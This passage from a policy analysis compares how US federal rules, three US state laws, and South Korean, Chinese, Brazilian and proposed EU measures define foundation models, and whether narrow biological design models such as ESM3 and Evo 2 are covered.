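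Under the order, reporting depended on training, so officials could learn about a model before its developer published it. This was an advantage over the ordinary duties in the AI Act, and it matters for biology, where most models are open-weight.

The Commerce Department based the duty on the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government collect information from industries important to national defence. On 26 January 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models. In September the bureau proposed permanent rules in the Federal Register's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). Every quarter, developers would have to report any training run above 10²⁶ operations that was under way or planned for the next six months. They would also have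 to answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds for models or computing clusters.

The proposal left out biological models. It repeated the five-part definition and said the bureau would deal with models above 10²³ operations in "a separate survey", but gave no date or questions for that survey. This supports the view that officials thought the biological threshold applied independently of that definition, but the permanent rules would not have included the threshold.

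One provision of the proposal would have suited biology, because it defined "company" to include non-profit bodies such as academic institutions and research centres. The AI Act requires a commercial activity, so it is uncertain whether it covers such developers.

*Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in AGORA, an online collection of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished when AGORA's editors copied the text in November 2024.

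Other parts of the order dealt with biological hazards without depending on the definition. They commissioned a study of the risks from models trained on biological data, and directed agencies that fund life-science research to require their grantees to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders. The screening requirement applied regardless of the software used to design the sequence.

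### The 2024 report on open weights

In the order, Biden also asked the Commerce Department whether to restrict the release of model weights. The department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) received 332 public comments and published its answer in July 2024.

NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) compares three policies: restricting release, monitoring the risks while preparing to act, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommends monitoring. The agency concluded that there was not enough evidence to justify restrictions, or to rule them out for future models. It wanted the government to collect evidence, set thresholds for particular risks and intervene when a risk crossed its threshold.

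The study took its scope from the five-part definition, so it excluded models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. NTIA acknowledged this limitation, because better designs let small models match larger ones. It made a partial exception for biological tools, arguing that sufficiently capable ones "of any scale" belonged in the discussion because of their potential use in weapons.

NTIA did not extend that exception to its method. It looked for marginal risk, meaning the extra risk from releasing a dual-use foundation model compared with the alternatives, including AI models outside the definition. A small biological model therefore counted as part of the baseline for judging larger models, even if it was hazardous itself.

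The monitoring plan also suited chatbots better than biological models. NTIA proposed to watch the most capable closed models, because open ones usually gain the same abilities later. It called this interval the "policymaking runway". Evo 2 had no such interval because the Arc Institute published its weights at launch, so officials could have judged its risks only during training.

NTIA's caution was reasonable given its evidence about language models. It acknowledged that proof of a danger might arrive only after a model was public and could no longer be recalled. It also accepted that limits on particular classes of model might be less burdensome than broad ones, and mentioned models trained on biological data as a possible target, but it did not work out what such a limit would look like.

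### Federal policy since the revocation

President Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The definition and both thresholds lost their legal force before the Commerce Department had finished its permanent rules.

His own order on advanced AI, Executive Order 14409 of 2 June 2026, instead sets out a voluntary scheme for "covered frontier models", according to the Congressional Research Service briefing *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Developers would give the government up to 30 days to examine a model before releasing it to other trusted partners. Agencies had until 1 August 2026 to create a classified process for deciding which models qualify, based on their cyber capabilities.

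This test is based on a dangerous ability instead of breadth, as a definition aimed at hazardous narrow models would need to be. But it covers only one kind of danger, so skill at designing proteins or toxic molecules would not make a model a covered frontier model.

The briefing describes no binding federal rule that defines biological or general-purpose models for release, though it focuses on cybersecurity and is not a full survey of federal rules. It characterises federal policy as largely voluntary. It also presents whether to require testing of some models before release as a question for Congress, which suggests that no general requirement existed. A bill to require such testing and a draft bill on frontier models were still proposals that July.

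Federal officials have sometimes intervened without a general rule. The Congressional Research Service notes that the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Lasting definitions that bind developers have come mainly from state laws.

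## Later definitions in California, New York, Illinois, South Korea, China and Brazil

California passed the first state law on the most powerful AI models in September 2025, eight months after President Trump revoked the federal order. New York followed in December 2025 and Illinois in July 2026. China has regulated generative AI services since August 2023, South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since January 2026, and Brazilian legislators have worked on a bill since 2023. The three state laws and Brazil's bill define a class of broad models. South Korea and China have no such class, so a scientific model isn't exempt from their rules just because it is narrow.

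### California's three conditions

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, defines a foundation model as an AI model that meets three conditions:

- its developer trained it "on a broad data set";
- its developer designed it "for generality of output";
- people can adapt it "to a wide range of distinctive tasks".

California's wording is almost identical to the European Parliament's 2023 definition. It includes the two conditions, on data and design, that the EU's negotiators had dropped, and it does not define "broad", "generality" or "distinctive" either.

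Most of the duties in California's law apply only to frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The revoked federal order used the same number as its general threshold (DLA Piper, 2025), but California did not copy the order's lower threshold for biological models.

The compute threshold alone therefore excludes the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models, as the order's general threshold did, so there is no need to decide whether Evo 2's genomes are a broad data set.

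That could change if biological models keep growing. At the growth rate that Epoch AI measured up to early 2024, a successor to Evo 2 would pass 10²⁶ operations a little under two years after Evo 2's release in February 2025. Growth may well have slowed since then, because each increase in size costs far more than the last. A model that large would be the first whose coverage depends on the three conditions.

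Evo 2's developer could reasonably argue that the model doesn't meet the first condition, because DNA is one kind of data however many species it comes from. The second condition is harder to judge. The words "of output" specify what has to be general, which the EU's "significant generality" leaves open. Since a language model's output is all text, the condition must concern the variety of what a model produces, not its format. On that reading, a model that writes genomes for bacteria and yeast has some generality of output. The third condition is the easiest to meet, as researchers have already adapted Evo 2 to human disease and to farm animals.

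Courts must also construe the law liberally, in line with its purposes. Its findings list biological attacks among the dangers of advanced AI, which would help a regulator argue that the law covers such a model. They also include the aim of not burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, which would help the developer argue that it does not. The first condition would probably still exclude a model trained only on DNA.

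### Where breadth counts without compute

Only the law's whistleblower protections apply to models on the basis of breadth alone, with no compute threshold for the model. Their definition of catastrophic risk covers any foundation model from a frontier developer, so an employee who handles safety incidents can report a danger from one of the company's smaller chatbots, and the company may not retaliate.

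Suppose the same company builds a protein-design model, and an employee thinks it could help someone make a weapon. The model is probably not a foundation model, so the danger would not count as a catastrophic risk, and the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

An earlier draft relied more on breadth. It would have required large developers to publish a protocol for testing their foundation models and allowed the Attorney General to update the definition of "foundation model", according to the bill digests in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). The enacted version replaced the protocol with a requirement that covers only frontier models, and it removed the Attorney General's power.

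### What a release triggers in California

The law defines deploying a model as making it available to a third party for use, modification, copying or combination with other software. Publishing weights clearly counts, but giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can help develop or evaluate it does not. The law has no equivalent of the EU's condition about commercial activity, so a non-profit institute could not avoid the definition by arguing that its release was academic.

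California requires a developer to publish a transparency report by the time it deploys a frontier model. The report must give the developer's website, a way to contact the developer, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any general restrictions on use. California therefore requires developers to disclose the types of output, whereas under the European Commission's test they help determine whether a model is covered.

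The law requires more of large frontier developers, those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, including their affiliates' revenue. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. Their transparency reports must also summarise the model's risk assessments and the results. Every frontier developer must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or to a suitable authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger.

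If a non-profit with revenue below the $500 million threshold trained a genome model above 10²⁶ operations, and a court accepted it as a foundation model, the non-profit would have to provide the seven items and report any incidents. It would not have to assess whether the model could help someone make a weapon, and it would not face the civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, which applies only to large developers. Biohub, the organisation behind ESM3, might be an exception, because the revenue of affiliates under common control counts towards the threshold. Its co-founder Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta, so Biohub would count as large if he also controls it in the legal sense.

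Teams that adapt other people's models can also fall outside the law. The 10²⁶ figure includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, so a frontier model remains one after a small biology team fine-tunes it on genomes. But a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, that much computing power to train the model. The team would have used only a tiny fraction of it, so on the natural reading the law would place no duties on the team. The European Commission's one-third rule has a similar result.

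One exclusion could reduce the duties on a broad model because a narrow model is available. The law's definition of catastrophic risk can cover a frontier model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, but it excludes the risk from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form from a source "other than a foundation model". The drafters were presumably thinking of textbooks and journals, but a free protein model outside the foundation model definition is also such a source, at least if its output counts as information. A chatbot company could then argue that similar output from its own model poses no catastrophic risk under the law, because anyone can already get it from the protein model.

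### New York's amended act

New York's RAISE Act originally covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*. In principle, a narrow protein model could have met both conditions.

New York's governor signed that version of the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed an amendment with those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), takes effect on 1 January 2027. It repeats California's three conditions word for word and keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not the cost test. Breadth is therefore a legal condition in New York, but the compute threshold already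 excludes all known narrow scientific models, which fall far below it.

New York's transparency report and framework closely follow California's, but some of its duties are stricter:

- A frontier developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours.
- A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement identifying its owners and contact persons, renew it every two years, and pay a share of the cost of administering the law.
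- The maximum penalty for a large developer rises to $3 million after a first violation.

Of the three states' requirements, the disclosure statement is the closest to registration. A large developer must submit it before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state, so the requirement can apply even without a release.

The amended act exempts accredited colleges and universities in New York to the extent that they do academic research on AI models. This is narrower than the EU's research exclusion, which depends on a model's sole purpose and also applies to companies. The New York exemption would not cover a Californian non-profit such as the Arc Institute. Non-profit status would not exempt the institute either, because the act's definition of a person explicitly includes non-governmental organisations.

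### Illinois and its auditors

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315)*). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law's definitions and thresholds as closely following those of California and New York. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* reports that the enacted law covers foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The three conditions on breadth appear unchanged in the engrossed bill, which predates the governor's signature (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*).

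The engrossed text requires the same transparency report when a developer releases a frontier model, but large developers must provide the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. From January 2027, they must also file a yearly disclosure statement. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident.

The main addition is an annual independent audit of large developers. In the engrossed text, the audits start in January 2028, and the auditor cannot have a financial interest in the developer. The auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. California's legislators had considered yearly audits from 2030, according to CalMatters, but left them out.

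An audit could reveal that a company is ignoring its published promises about biological risk. But it would cover only frontier models, so a chatbot company with a side project in protein design could leave the design model out of its framework, and the auditor would have nothing about it to examine.

### South Korea regulates uses, outputs and size

South Korea's AI Basic Act defines AI broadly enough to include a spam filter. It describes an AI system as one that infers results such as predictions, recommendations and decisions, with some autonomy and adaptability, according to the translation by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025). The Act has no category for general-purpose or foundation models.

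South Korea's duties apply to narrower classes of AI. Eichen's *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act* describes transparency duties for generative and high-impact AI, safety requirements for frontier models, and broader governance duties.

High-impact AI is defined by use and covers systems that could significantly affect life, safety or fundamental rights in listed areas such as drinking water, medical devices, loan assessments and student assessment. The list includes the safe management of nuclear materials, but not pathogens or toxic chemicals. The government can add areas by decree if they significantly affect the protection of human life, and it could try to add biological design that way. Even then, the category would cover systems used in that area, and no company would declare an attacker's use of a downloaded model.

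The Act defines generative AI as systems that produce text, sound, images, video and various other outputs by imitating the structure and characteristics of their input data. This fairly describes ESM3, which learned the patterns of natural proteins and generates new ones, and it also fits molecule generators. Under this definition, a small chemistry model can fall within the law even if it is narrow and inexpensive to train.

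The resulting duties are slight. Asia Business Daily's *Generative and High-Impact AI Must Be Clearly Labeled as 'AI'*, a report on South Korea's draft decree, describes two of them. Businesses must tell users in advance that a product or service uses generative or high-impact AI, and they must clearly label output that people could mistake for reality, such as deepfakes. If Biohub offers ESM3 to scientists in Seoul, it may have to tell them that ESM3 is AI, though they would already know this.

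South Korea's safety requirements apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet conditions on how advanced and risky they are. Companies with such systems must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life and report to the science ministry. Neither the threshold nor the conditions require a system to handle a broad range of tasks, so a biological model trained with that much compute could qualify, although no known biological model comes near the threshold. Such a model is less likely to qualify under the laws of the three American states.

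*One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by the Washington think tank ITIF, criticises the Act for broad definitions and "blunt regulatory triggers". It recommends narrowing "AI system" to systems that create novel governance challenges. This would exclude the spam filter, but officials would have to decide which challenges are novel, and a protein-design model might fit the narrower definition better than many chatbots.

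South Korea's government approved a revised enforcement decree for the Basic AI Act on 14 July 2026. The changes listed in MLex's *South Korea approves revised enforcement decree for Basic AI Act* (2026) concern public procurement, vulnerable groups and support for start-ups, and none affects which models are covered. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* advises American companies to assess their compliance before launching a product in Korea.

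### China regulates content for the public

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August 2023, apply to services that use generative AI to produce text, images, audio, video or other content for the public in mainland China. They do not mention how many tasks a model can do. They cover a program that only writes poems if the public can use it, but not a very capable general model that only a company's own staff use.

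The measures also exempt companies, universities and research bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. The measures regulate the service, so they may not cover uploading model weights for other scientists.

Providers must use lawful training data, label some generated content, and stop and report illegal content. A service that can shape public opinion or mobilise people must also pass a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities. In practice, companies seek official clearance before they open a chatbot to the public. These rules are aimed at political and social content, which protein models produce little of.

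A regulator could read "other content" broadly enough to include protein sequences, and an open website where anybody in China can generate them might count as a service to the public. The provider would then have to follow the general rules on data and content, but the security assessment would be unlikely to apply. If the Chinese developers of the protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B had shared it only with researchers, the measures would probably have required nothing of them.

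### Brazil's pending bill

Brazil's bill 2338 of 2023 is the closest of the six to the EU AI Act. The Senate passed it in December 2024 and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, which set up a special committee to examine it. The bill does not appear to have become law. This section describes the Senate's wording, which the Chamber may change.

The Senate's text defines a general-purpose AI system as one based on a model trained on large-scale data. The system must be able to perform a wide variety of distinct tasks and serve different purposes, including ones it was not specifically developed or trained for. It may also be integrated into various other systems. The European article has no equivalent of the phrase about unplanned purposes.

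ESM3 and Evo 2 raise the same question in Brazil as in the EU, whether a model can be general within one field. The case for including them is slightly stronger under the Brazilian bill, because researchers have found uses for both models that their developers did not plan, but "different purposes" could mean purposes outside biology. The bill has no compute threshold, so the smaller versions would need the same analysis. A separate category for generative AI would not help to include them, because it lists text, images, audio, video and software code.

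Under the bill, a developer of a general-purpose or generative system would have to document it and make a preliminary assessment of its risks, including systemic risk. A developer that found systemic risk would have further duties before marketing the system, such as documenting its tests, recording the risks it could not remove and publishing a summary of the training data. Developers would have to report serious incidents to the authorities. Unlike the EU Act, the bill would require some risk assessment of every general-purpose model, including one that processes only DNA, if that model counted as general-purpose.

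### The six laws applied to three models

The small chemistry model in the table is the kind of molecule generator that Collaborations Pharmaceuticals redirected to design toxic compounds. The results assume that the released model is available in the territory in question.

| Law | Words for breadth | Other conditions | Main release duty | ESM3, largest version | Evo 2 | Small chemistry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
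| California, SB 53 | Broad data set; designed for generality of output; adaptable to a wide range of distinctive tasks | More than 10²⁶ operations | Transparency report; large developers add a framework and risk summaries | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same, plus a disclosure statement from large developers | Outside | Outside | Outside |
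| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | More than 10²⁶ operations | Same as New York, plus yearly audits of large developers | Outside | Outside | Outside |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | None | Generative output, a listed use, or very high compute | Notice to users; risk management for the largest systems | Notice at most | Notice at most | Notice at most |
| China, 2023 measures | None | Generated content offered to the public | Security assessment and filing, if the service can influence public opinion | Probably outside | Probably outside | Probably outside |
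| Brazil, bill 2338 (Senate text) | Capable of a wide variety of distinct tasks; serves different purposes | Large-scale training data | Documentation and risk assessment | Unclear | Unclear | Probably outside |

### Designed to be general, or capable of it

The American state definitions depend partly on what the developer intended to make, since the model must be "designed for generality of output", whereas the EU and Brazilian definitions depend on what the model can do.

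A developer can describe a model's design before training, since it has already chosen the data and training method and knows what it wants the model to do, but nobody can test the model's capability until it exists and has been tried on many tasks. California's legislators evidently value early certainty, because the state's technology department must review the frontier definitions each year and consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply.

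The department must also consider whether outsiders can verify that a model is covered. Design is harder for them to verify than ability, because they can read a developer's papers and advertisements but not its planning documents. They can test a model's abilities themselves if they have access to it.

Companies might also understate what their systems can do to avoid meeting a capability test, as Uuk and colleagues warned, or understate what they meant to build to avoid meeting a design test. Microsoft Research's statement that NatureLM is not a general-purpose language model settles little in the EU. In California it would at least be evidence of what Microsoft meant to build, if the model were large enough for the law to cover. A regulator could answer that Microsoft deliberately mixed general text into the instruction data, which is also evidence of design.

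The greater weakness of a design test is that it excludes models that turn out to be general without anyone planning it. If a company builds a large model to predict the effects of mutations and later finds that it also designs enzymes, answers questions and plans experiments, the model might be capable of a wide range of distinct tasks. It would still fall outside the states' wording, because all three conditions must hold and nobody designed it for generality. Meeting the condition on adaptability, which concerns what people can later do with a model, would not change that.

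A court could reduce this problem by inferring design from what the developer did instead of what it hoped for. Self-supervised training on all available data, with no particular task in mind, looks like a design for generality whatever the company planned. Wang and colleagues similarly classify models by how developers train them. Inferring design from training works fairly well for chatbots. For ESM3, it would show a design for generality among proteins, which would reopen the dispute about fields.

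The EU's capability test also leaves a gap, because it requires competence. A model designed for general use that does most tasks badly could be a foundation model in California but fall outside the EU definition. In practice, few companies would use 10²⁶ operations to train such a model.

Neither wording would have covered the molecule generator, which its developers designed for a single job. Its danger came from a use nobody had planned. A definition based on the designer's aims is poorly suited to covering such uses, but one based on the number of tasks the model performs would also have missed it.

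In an annual review starting by 1 January 2027, California's department is to make recommendations on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer", but not "foundation model". New York's office, which must report every year from January 2028, can recommend changes to any part of its law, including the three conditions.

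## Proposals to bring narrow hazardous models under the rules

The reviews due in California and New York may eventually change those states' definitions, but the most detailed proposals for covering narrow models concern the EU. Officials could interpret the AI Act more broadly, rewrite the Guidelines, amend the Act, use a separate law on biotechnology, or test for named dangerous capabilities. The sections below apply each change to Evo 2, to a small-molecule generator like the one Collaborations Pharmaceuticals redirected towards poisons, and to two versions of ESM3: the largest, which is far above the 10²³ FLOP threshold, and the open one, which is far below it.

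### Reading the present text more widely

Hopkins wants the AI Office to publish guidance adopting one of her two arguments, either the one about "language" or the one about generality within biology. Qureshi and colleagues propose that the Commission designate ESM3, publish the decision and inform the provider. They call this the easiest short-term remedy.

The Commission could issue general guidance or make individual decisions without Parliament or the Council, probably within months. Hopkins prefers general guidance, because a series of individual decisions would resemble courts making law one case at a time. She also points out that developers who read the current Guidelines may reasonably conclude that they have no duties, and so leave out safeguards.

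If biological sequences counted as language, the largest ESM3 and the larger Evo 2 would meet the criterion, but the open ESM3 would still have too little compute. The molecule generator would also have too little, even if officials counted the strings of symbols that chemists use to write molecules as language. Accepting generality within biology might cover the open ESM3, because that interpretation sets no minimum compute. It would not cover the generator, which does little more than one task.

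An interpretation clarifies what a law already meant, so it would also apply to models already on the market, and a university could learn that it had been a provider all along. The provider of a designated model could also challenge the designation in court, citing the Commission's own example of a model of physical systems. The Commission would be in a stronger position if it changed the Guidelines first.

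### Writing generality within a field into the Guidelines

Qureshi and colleagues prefer to combine designation with a revision of the Guidelines. They suggest the Commission could delete the language requirement, create an exemption from it, or add a test for models that do a wide range of distinct tasks within one specialised field, such as protein biology.

Deleting the requirement would be simple, but every model above 10²³ FLOP would then meet the criterion, including the chess and weather models in the Commission's examples. The Commission could exclude them only by arguing that their tasks are narrow. Exempting biological-sequence models from the requirement would bring in the largest ESM3 and Evo 2 models without affecting models in other sciences.

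A test of generality within a field fits the wording of the Act better, but somebody has to decide where a field ends and when two tasks differ. One workable rule would treat tasks as distinct if scientists need different kinds of evidence to check them. That would separate structure prediction from sequence design. Scientists check rain, wind and temperature forecasts against later weather readings, so a weather model would not become general-purpose by predicting all three. Under this rule, there is a good case for calling ESM3 and Evo 2 general, and almost none for the molecule generator.

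The Commission can revise the Guidelines on its own, and it went from the April 2025 draft to the July text in three months. It can also draw on six external studies on identifying and classifying general-purpose models and assessing their risks, which its scientific service, the Joint Research Centre (2025), released in October 2025.

A revision that kept the compute threshold would not cover the open version of ESM3. A threshold low enough to include it would also cover many models from small laboratories, and those laboratories would lose the quick check that makes the present test useful. Even for the models it covered, a revision alone would impose only the ordinary duties. For an open-source model, those duties are easy for a university to meet and do not address pathogens.

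### Separating systemic risk from general purpose

Qureshi and colleagues also suggest amending Article 51 so that the Commission could designate any model that meets the criteria in Annex XIII, whether or not it is general-purpose. They consider this robust but slow.

To cover narrow models, legislators would have to reword the definition of systemic risk in Article 3 and the duties in Article 55 as well as Article 51, because all three are limited to general-purpose models. They would also have to specify that a biological model should be compared with the most advanced models of its own kind. They should keep the 10²⁵ FLOP presumption limited to general-purpose models, because otherwise a very large weather model would count as a systemic risk by default.

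With those changes, the Commission could designate either size of ESM3, or Evo 2, if it had evidence of dangerous ability. The molecule generator would be eligible in principle, and recital 110 mentions chemical as well as biological risks. But most of the criteria in the annex measure size or reach, and a small company's program scores low on all of those. The legislators would have to state that poor results in a safety evaluation can be enough alone to designate a model.

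This amendment would let the Commission require the developer of a narrow model to look for misuse without first claiming that the model is broad. It would affect few academic groups, but those groups would have to meet the full set of duties, including protecting the weights from theft, which makes little sense once the developer has published them.

Parliament and the Council would have to agree on an amendment on biological models. Issue 101 of The EU AI Act Newsletter, citing POLITICO, reports that talks on the Digital Omnibus, their recent attempt to amend the Act, collapsed over machinery and medical devices. The talks collapsed even though rules that the negotiators wanted to postpone were due to apply that August. They reached a deal by July 2026. An amendment on biological models would have no such deadline and could easily take years.

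### The European Biotech Act

Halstead argued in 2024 that biological tools would probably need their own policy response. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed something of the kind in the *European Biotech Act*, a bill mostly about investment, clinical trials and getting health products to market faster. One chapter deals with the misuse of biotechnology, and two of its articles cover "AI models in biological applications".

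In the bill's recitals, the Commission writes that biological models outside the AI Act can pose systemic biological risks. These models include specialised tools and "more general models trained on large datasets of biological sequences" that people can adapt to a variety of tasks. ESM3 and Evo 2 closely fit the second description, so the Commission seems to assume that the Act leaves out at least some models like them. This counts against Hopkins's view that the AI Office need only clarify that the Act covers them, but not conclusively, because the bill also addresses biological risks from models that the Act does cover.

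Neither the AI Office nor the Scientific Panel appears to have published a position on narrow biological models in 2026. However, the AI Office has commissioned evaluations from a consortium led by FAR.AI, which will study how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. SecureBio (2026), a biosecurity organisation, announced in February that it would help develop them. This work may do little about models that the AI Act leaves out, because it is meant to help implement the Act and addresses a danger usually associated with chatbots.

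The bill would work as follows:

- An Advisory Group on Biosecurity, with up to 25 independent experts, would monitor the abilities and risks of biological models throughout their life cycle.
- If the group had reasonable grounds to suspect that a model outside the AI Act posed "biological systemic risk", it would have to send a "qualified alert" to the Commission and the member states. Half of its members could also trigger an alert.
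- The alert would identify a contact at the developer and give the factual basis for the concern.
- The Commission and the member states would then have to take "appropriate measures to ensure a proper control of risks".

If the AI Act did cover the model, the group would inform the Scientific Panel, which could alert the AI Office.

These articles set no compute threshold and do not require a model to have broad capabilities, so the group could monitor Evo 2 and both the open and the largest versions of ESM3. The molecule generator is probably outside their scope, because the Commission's description focuses on biological sequences and the risk covered is biological.

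The bill's main weakness is that its articles on AI require nothing of developers, who would not have to notify anybody, test a model or delay its release. The bill also does not define "appropriate measures", so an authority that wanted to stop a release would probably need a power from some other law. The Commission could propose new regulation in response to a risk, but that would start another legislative procedure. The article on responding to alerts also mistakenly refers to the group's task of encouraging dialogue instead of the paragraph on alerts.

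The group would also have to notice a dangerous model in time. The 1,131 tools found for the Global Risk Index come to about 45 for each of the group's 25 experts. The European Commission expects the group to work closely with scientists and companies. A developer who volunteered information during training could give the group a chance to act before release. The arrangement would cost academic developers almost nothing.

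Another part of the same chapter would affect people who have already downloaded a model. Sellers of listed products, such as certain genetic sequences, would have to check each customer's identity and legitimate need, refuse suspicious orders and report them within 24 hours. Benchtop machines that make DNA would need built-in screening. The checks would also apply to universities and other bodies that are not businesses. Member states could fine businesses up to 5% of worldwide turnover. The checks would apply regardless of which model, if any, had designed a sequence. They would not stop someone from making a toxic small molecule, which requires no DNA.

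The bill is not yet law. In April 2026 the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) described it as a proposal, with a second Biotech Act on industrial biotechnology expected later in the year. Commission staff published the supporting analysis (European Commission, 2026) on 26 May, five months after the bill. Around June, Mondaq's *Bridging The Gap* reported that full negotiations had not begun and that the bill was waiting for translation into all EU languages.

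The Brussels Times' *EU nations adopt stance on biotech law overhaul* reported that the Council agreed a position in June, but only on a companion directive about genetically modified micro-organisms and organs. PharmaSource's *The European Biotech Act Explained* projected that the Act would be adopted in late 2026 or 2027 and apply from 2027 or 2028, and the later dates now look more realistic.

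The delay gives Parliament and the Council time to strengthen the articles on AI. They could, for example, require developers of certain biological models to submit their own risk assessments to the Advisory Group before release. This would probably be quicker than reopening the AI Act, because Parliament and the Council are already considering the bill.

### Testing for named capabilities

Smith, Rose and colleagues describe biological tools as narrow but highly capable in *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, a policy paper from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. A definition based on breadth misses such tools. Qureshi and colleagues summarise two further papers from the Centre. In January 2025, Moulange, Nelson and Wünn concluded that the AI Act does not easily accommodate models that specialise in one field. That July, Moulange, Rose and others published a method for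 assessing biological tools by capability, which links particular abilities to steps in the chain leading to an attack.

A law of this kind would name dangerous capabilities in general terms, such as substantially helping someone design a harmful pathogen or a toxic chemical. It would set a threshold for each capability and attach duties to any model that reached it. The same test would apply regardless of a model's breadth or compute, so it would cover Evo 2, the molecule generator and the open version of ESM3, though none of them would be certain to reach a threshold.

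A capability test could also reward precautions. Evo 2's developers left human viruses out of its training data, which could spare them further duties under a capability test but not under a compute threshold. The test would have to consider modified copies of the model too.

Altered copies are also the main difficulty with the molecule generator. A test of the original program, before its developers changed it to favour toxic compounds, would have missed the danger. But if the test covers anything a model could do after small changes, almost every molecule generator might fail, including the many that add nothing to what a competent chemist can already do. The test would therefore have to measure how much a model adds to existing tools, and nobody has yet done that experiment for design models.

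*The "If-Then" Approach to AI Biosecurity* (2025), a blog post on a report by the US National Academies, describes one way to proceed with so little evidence. Governments would agree in advance which developments would justify action, and act only if those occurred, rather than restrict research because of hypothetical risks. Legislators could then agree on the principle while scientists improved the tests. But such a development might first appear in a model whose weights are already public, so the tests would have to take place before release.

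A binding law of this kind would probably take several years, because the tests are not ready. Ruiz Serra and colleagues distinguish technical capability from readiness for real-world use, and a good benchmark score shows only technical capability. The Advisory Group could start earlier, because the Biotech bill would have it help prepare guidance on biological models.

The workload depends on how many models need a full assessment. If each took a specialist a week (an invented figure), the 1,131 known tools would take one person more than two decades, while the 57 scored in the Global Risk Index would take just over a year. Most academic developers could answer a short questionnaire and have nothing further to do. However, the initial screening must not rely on model size, or it would exclude the small models that the capability test is meant to find.

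In the table, "covered" means the model would count as general-purpose, which does not by itself impose safety duties. The times are rough estimates.

| Change | Who decides, and how soon | ESM3, largest | ESM3, open | Evo 2, 40 billion parameters | Small chemistry model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count biological sequences as "language" | Commission, within months | Covered | Outside: too little compute | Covered | Outside: too little compute |
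| Add a field test to the Guidelines and keep the compute threshold | Commission, within about a year | Covered | Outside: too little compute | Covered | Outside: too little compute and nearly one task |
| Amend Article 51 | Parliament and Council, several years | Could be designated | Could be designated | Could be designated | Possible but unlikely |
| Adopt the Biotech bill as proposed | Parliament and Council, 2027 or later | Monitored | Monitored | Monitored | Probably outside |
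| Set duties by named capability | Parliament and Council, several years | Depends on test results | Depends on test results | Depends on test results | Depends on test results |

None of these changes could recall copies that have already been downloaded. Qureshi and colleagues also suggest adding model weights to the EU's export-control list, but that would not recall downloaded copies either, and it would not cover misuse inside the EU.

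### Objections to wider coverage

Ruiz Serra and colleagues list beneficial uses of biological models, including drug discovery, crop improvement and environmental monitoring. They also find that Europe is behind, with only one European institution, the Technical University of Munich, among the top 20 developers worldwide. A new regulatory burden could slow useful research in Europe, which already does too little of it.

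Hopkins replies that the Act has tiers, so only the most powerful models would face the strictest duties, and that the research exemption protects academic work. Her point about tiers is good, but the exemption is a weaker answer because Evo 2, one of the models that worry her, comes from a non-profit institute that could try to use it. If it succeeded, the law would exempt a model because of who made it, however dangerous it was. EU rules would also apply to American and Chinese developers who supply Europe, so they would not put only European laboratories at a disadvantage, though a foreign developer might tell Europeans not to use its model to avoid the rules.

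Compliance is a problem for small groups. A university laboratory may consist of a professor and a few doctoral students, none of whom has written a regulatory file. In the European Commission's public consultation on the Biotech Act, 212 of 359 respondents (59%) agreed that difficulties in implementing regulation were a barrier to using AI in biotechnology research. The figure doesn't measure opinion in the whole field, because respondents chose to take part and many were companies.

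Exempting every small group would also exempt the small hazardous models. It would be better to have someone else do the monitoring and assessment. The Biotech bill gives the monitoring to a public body, and a research funder could pay for outside assessments of the few models that need them, as it already pays for computing time. This would also weaken the incentive to move abroad that Halstead warned about. The cost would fall on the public budget, which seems right for research that the public mostly wants.

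The hardest objection to answer is that a list of dangerous capabilities shows attackers where to look. The Global Risk Index withheld the names of its tools, as Manlangit and colleagues noted, but a law cannot withhold such details, because developers have to know what it requires of them.

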